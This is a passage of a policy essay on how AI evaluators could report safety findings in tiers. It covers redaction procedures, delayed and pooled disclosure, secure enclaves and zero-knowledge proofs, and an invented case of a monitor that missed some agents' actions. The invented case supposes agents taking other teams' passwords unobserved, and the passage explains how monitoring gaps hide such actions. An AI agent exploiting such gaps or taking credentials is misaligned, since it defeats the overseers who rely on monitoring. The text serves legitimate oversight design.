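The public wouldn't receive findings directly in this scheme. It would depend on the experts, who advise the government and the developers but would have to keep much of what they learn secure. The scheme therefore also needs a public version of the findings, and ISED has useful advice on what to substitute for withheld material. An evaluator that can't release a set of dangerous test questions can explain how it made and checked them, and perhaps publish harmless invented examples. In the monitoring case, it could publish a made-up transcript that resembles the real ones but reveals nothing about the company's systems.

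### Full results for government and a minimum for the public

Another proposal is for developers to report evaluation results from both before and after they apply safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that either result can mislead on its own. A model that refuses every dangerous request may lack dangerous knowledge, or it may have a great deal that somebody could extract by getting past its safeguards.

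They illustrated this with four models from 2024. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned some of the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

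| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 70–75% | About 50% |
| **o1** | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 55% | 10–15% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 45% | 10–15% |

Only four to six answers make up 10–15% of 39 requests, so the differences among the last three models' refusals mean little. A public report on refusals alone would have made o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look equally safe, even though o1 could have given much more knowledge to a thief who stole it or a user who broke its safeguards. Developers would therefore need to protect o1 more carefully.

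Bowen and colleagues would require developers to give a government institute both sets of results and the methods. The institute would write a public summary for the developer to include in its system card. Where details are too dangerous to publish, the public would learn at least whether the model had crossed a set threshold of ability.

How much the public learns from that minimum depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 60% on the chemistry questions, o1 and GPT-4o both fail, but if it is 80%, all four models pass. Reporting that a model stayed "below the threshold" therefore means little unless readers also know the threshold and who chose it.

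The design also relies on the institute being free to publish, and the American institute has mostly not been free to do so since June 2026. A law could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for publishing the summary.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 divided the company's results between the public and the government, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on dangerous abilities and safeguards, without sensitive details, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection. The paper scored the policy at 90% for sharing results but only 50% for replication, because the policy didn't require any outsider to repeat the tests.

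### Publishing later, or without names

Some information is dangerous only for a while. Publishing a description of a gap in a developer's monitor before the developer fixes it could help an attacker, and later models might learn about the gap from their training data. After the fix, there is much less reason to keep it secret.

Software security has a well-tested practice for such cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it also publicly announces that it has reported a flaw, within about a week of doing so, naming the maker and the product but giving no technical details.

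An AI evaluator could do the same by announcing within a week that it has found a gap in a company's monitoring, then publishing the details once the company has repaired it or the deadline has passed. The early notice matters because a developer could release its next model during a 90-day silence, when customers would most want to know about the gap. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that reports include a timeline of who received the results and when, which would let readers see who knew about the gap when the model was released.

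Delaying publication works poorly for trade secrets, which may stay valuable for years, and for weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix. A fixed deadline would expose them while disclosure could still do harm, and an open-ended delay would amount to permanent redaction.

#### Pooled findings

Evaluators can also protect a developer by combining its results with those of other developers. Kolt and colleagues propose removing companies' names from potentially damaging reports before sharing the reports with other developers and experts, while still giving the names to trusted government bodies.

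Suppose five developers report that 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 12% of their agents' activity goes unmonitored. The average is 3%, which hides the one company with a serious problem. If the evaluator publishes the range as well, readers learn that the worst figure is 12% but not whose it is.

That anonymity may not last. The other four companies each have a reason to announce that the 12% isn't theirs, and once they all have, everyone will know whose it is. To prevent this, the agreement would have to forbid companies from revealing their own figures, as banking rules do with examiners' ratings. Kolt and colleagues add that readers may recognise a company from the kind of test it ran. Pooling can show how common a fault is and whether it is spreading, but it puts very little pressure on any one developer to fix it.

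### How a redaction process could work

Even a detailed public report needs a procedure for removing secrets. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but they leave open how long that should be and who settles disagreements. A complete procedure could look like this:

1. The evaluator sends the developer the full report and marks the passages it already considers sensitive.
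2. The developer has ten working days to correct facts and propose redactions. For each one, it names the ground and explains what harm publication would do. The grounds could be the four that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other parties' confidential information. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator publishes.
3. The evaluator accepts the redaction, rejects it, or offers a less revealing wording, such as "a few percent" in place of an exact figure.
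4. If they still disagree, a person whom both sides chose before the review reads the passage and decides within five days. The rest of the report comes out on time.
5. The evaluator marks every redaction in the published text, sets a date for reconsidering those made for security, and adds a redaction statement.

The fourth step is the hardest to arrange. A developer is unlikely to let the evaluator make the final decision about its trade secrets, but if the developer decides, it can remove unfavourable findings by calling them commercially sensitive. A retired judge could weigh the two sides' interests but might not understand the technology. A specialist would understand it but has probably worked for one of the companies. Both sides would accept some bad decisions in return for a quick answer.

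#### Writing the redaction statement

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains a good example of a redaction statement. METR judged the five redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 by the same four criteria it had used in 2025.

METR agreed that publishing the five passages Anthropic redacted would have had downsides for the company without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these passages contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction "public safety", and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate.

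The statement also had an important gap. Anthropic had told METR other things in private correspondence that did not appear in the report, and METR did not review whether each omission was appropriate. METR published some of this information itself. For example, it disclosed that an automated check for bad incentives in training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments, and that a basic human review had found those environments no more worrying than the rest.

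A better statement would cover omissions as well as redactions, and would tell readers in which direction the missing material points. For the invented case, it might read:

> The developer removed two passages from the report. One explains how the monitor recognises agents, and we agree that it would help an attacker. The other describes how long staff took to notice the fault. The developer called this commercially sensitive. We disagree, but its removal does not change our conclusions. The report also leaves out a fact that we learned in confidence and that makes us less sure the repair covers every kind of agent.

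A reader of this statement doesn't learn the secret but does learn not to rely too heavily on the repair.

### Three versions of the same finding

Under a tiered system, the evaluator could write three accounts of the gap:

| Reader | What the version contains | What the reader can check | What the reader can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | The dates, the 96% coverage, the two stolen passwords, the three missing days, the repair and the redaction statement | Whether the figures fit the developer's earlier claim of more than 99%; whether the fault returns in later reports | Whether the evaluator saw all the logs; whether staff judged the alarms correctly |
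| **Regulator** | All of this, plus the cause, the transcripts of both incidents, the staff's response and a random sample of unmonitored actions | Whether the incidents were as minor as the public version suggests; whether the public version is fair | Whether the sample was truly random; whether the logs were complete |
| **Evaluator** | All the surviving logs, the monitor itself, and interviews with staff | The count of missed actions; the alarms; whether the repair works | The 6,000 actions with no records; anything the logs never captured |

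The regulator needs the two transcripts as well as the random sample, because a random sample is good for checking broad claims but is unlikely to catch rare events. If the sample contains 300 of the 34,000 surviving actions, there is less than a 2% chance that it includes either of the stolen passwords. If all 300 are harmless, the regulator can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the 34,000 were harmful, but that could still be about 340 actions.

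The regulator should also receive the public version. Unlike the public, it will have read the full account, so it can easily tell whether "the monitor missed some agents for 20 days" is a fair summary.

Evaluators don't all get the same information either. In a January 2026 paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of information. For safeguards, the minimal level is a list of those the developer uses. The substantial level adds measurements such as how often a monitor is right, and the comprehensive level adds direct access to the safeguards themselves.

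Only the comprehensive level would be likely to expose the gap in the invented example. The list would correctly include the monitor, and the measurements could look excellent because they would cover only the actions the monitor received. To find the gap, an evaluator would have to start some agents and check whether the monitor detected them, or compare the monitor's records with the agents' own logs.

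### Can each side keep its secrets during a test?

Tiered reports control what readers learn after a review. Some technical methods could also limit what the evaluator and the developer learn about each other during the review. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, design and training data, while the evaluator wants to keep its test questions out of the model's training.

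Volkswagen is a warning example. Its cars contained software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software used the low-emission settings only during the test, so the cars polluted far more on the road. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and can record every question that reaches its model through an API. Some developers offer not to keep such records, but an evaluator can't verify that they don't.

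The simplest solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and passes on only the result. This needs no new technology, but the developer must give up some control, and the two sides must find an intermediary they both trust.

A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, could do a similar job. The developer loads the encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and the chip shows both of them which program it is running. Only the score leaves the enclave. In an early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the enclave could run only a standard benchmark, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that everyone involved also had to be online at the same time.

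With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement about its model without revealing the model:

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that it calculates from the weights and that changes if they change.
2. It runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that the model with this fingerprint gave these answers.
3. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the released model has the same fingerprint, the developer hasn't swapped it for another after the test.

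Such proofs take a great deal of extra computing for a large model. The versions that Bucknall and colleagues examined also let the developer see the whole test, so they protected only the developer's confidential information.

Fingerprints on their own take little effort and are already practical. If the developer in the invented case had given an outsider a fingerprint of each day's logs, the evaluator could have confirmed that nobody had altered the 17 surviving days. The fingerprints couldn't have restored the other three days or proved that the logs had recorded everything.

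Evaluators can also query records without reading them. The evaluator writes a program, and the developer runs it on the logs and shares only the totals. A program that compared the actions agents took with the actions the monitor received would have found all the missed actions on the days with surviving logs. But in one proposal of this kind, the developer must read and approve the program first, which reveals what the evaluator is looking for. A program also finds only what its author thought to look for. Somebody still has to read the transcript to understand why an agent took another team's password.

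Hiding the test from the developer also has a drawback, since the developer is then less able to help. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could offer much of that help by giving evaluators more access and information. They think greater independence may well be worth the time evaluators might then waste rediscovering what the company already knew.

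### How each design can fail

A reporting system can fail because developers stop testing, withhold records or redact bad news, or because the public draws false reassurance from what it reads. The designs have different weak points:

| Design | Stops testing | Withholds records | Redacts bad news | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary with an exit clause** | Little added risk | Little added risk | High risk: it can block every finding | High risk if readers don't know about the clause |
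| **Detailed report with narrow redactions** | Some risk | Some risk while access is voluntary | Low risk if somebody else settles disputes | Lowest risk |
| **Different facts for different readers** | Some risk under a legal duty; protection from liability helps | Some risk, because rivals will read part of it | Low risk for government readers | High risk without a public version |
| **Full results for government, minimum for the public** | Some risk unless the law requires the tests | Depends on the institute's powers | Low risk if the institute writes the summary | High risk if the threshold is secret |
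| **Delayed publication** | Lower risk: the developer can repair the fault first | Lower risk | Lower risk for faults it can repair | High risk until the details appear, unless there is early notice |
| **Pooled findings** | Lower risk | Lower risk | Lower risk | High risk: an average hides the worst company |
| **Mutual-privacy methods** | No direct effect | Lower risk: records needn't leave the company | No direct effect | Some risk: a valid proof can support a weak test |

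The ways of dividing findings that worry developers least tend to be the most likely to mislead the public. Delayed publication with early notice comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, but only for faults the developer can fix.

None of the designs requires a developer to look for problems. An outsider found the invented gap by reading the logs. If the developer had shared only its own test results, every version of the report would have omitted it. A tiered system therefore needs either a duty to test or an evaluator who can search for problems independently. It would also help if reports listed the tests that developers ran but didn't report, as *Evaluation Cards* recommends.

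### Do private tiers weaken public pressure?

Critics can object that private versions put too little pressure on developers. If a journalist asks about a gap in a company's monitoring, the company can answer that the regulator and the evaluator know all about it. Customers can't compare companies' monitoring, and the evaluator, who knows the most, can't punish anyone. A tiered system reduces public embarrassment, which may be the only pressure left.

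Boards and regulators who read the private versions can do more than the public can, if they are willing to act. A board can delay a model's release, and a regulator with legal powers can demand changes or impose a fine. But a regulator may be short of staff or reluctant to upset an important company, and if the public never hears about the problem, the public can't ask why the regulator did nothing.

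A stronger reply is that public pressure requires only a few facts: how long the gap lasted, how much it affected, what the agents did, whether the developer has repaired the gap, and whether its earlier claims were misleading. Once the gap is repaired, these facts would not help an attacker much, and none of them is a trade secret. The developer's published response and later progress reports would give journalists and customers a reason to return to the subject.

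The objection is therefore strong if everyone else can remove what they dislike before the public sees the findings, but much weaker if the public version has a fixed minimum that neither the developer nor the regulator can cut.

Weaknesses that nobody can repair are harder to deal with. If a company's monitor could never reliably follow agents that start other agents, an exact description of the weakness might stay dangerous for years. The evaluator could still tell the public that the company's monitoring has a serious weakness, that no repair is expected soon, and that the company is using the agents anyway. People could then ask the company why it is using them, without learning how the weakness works.
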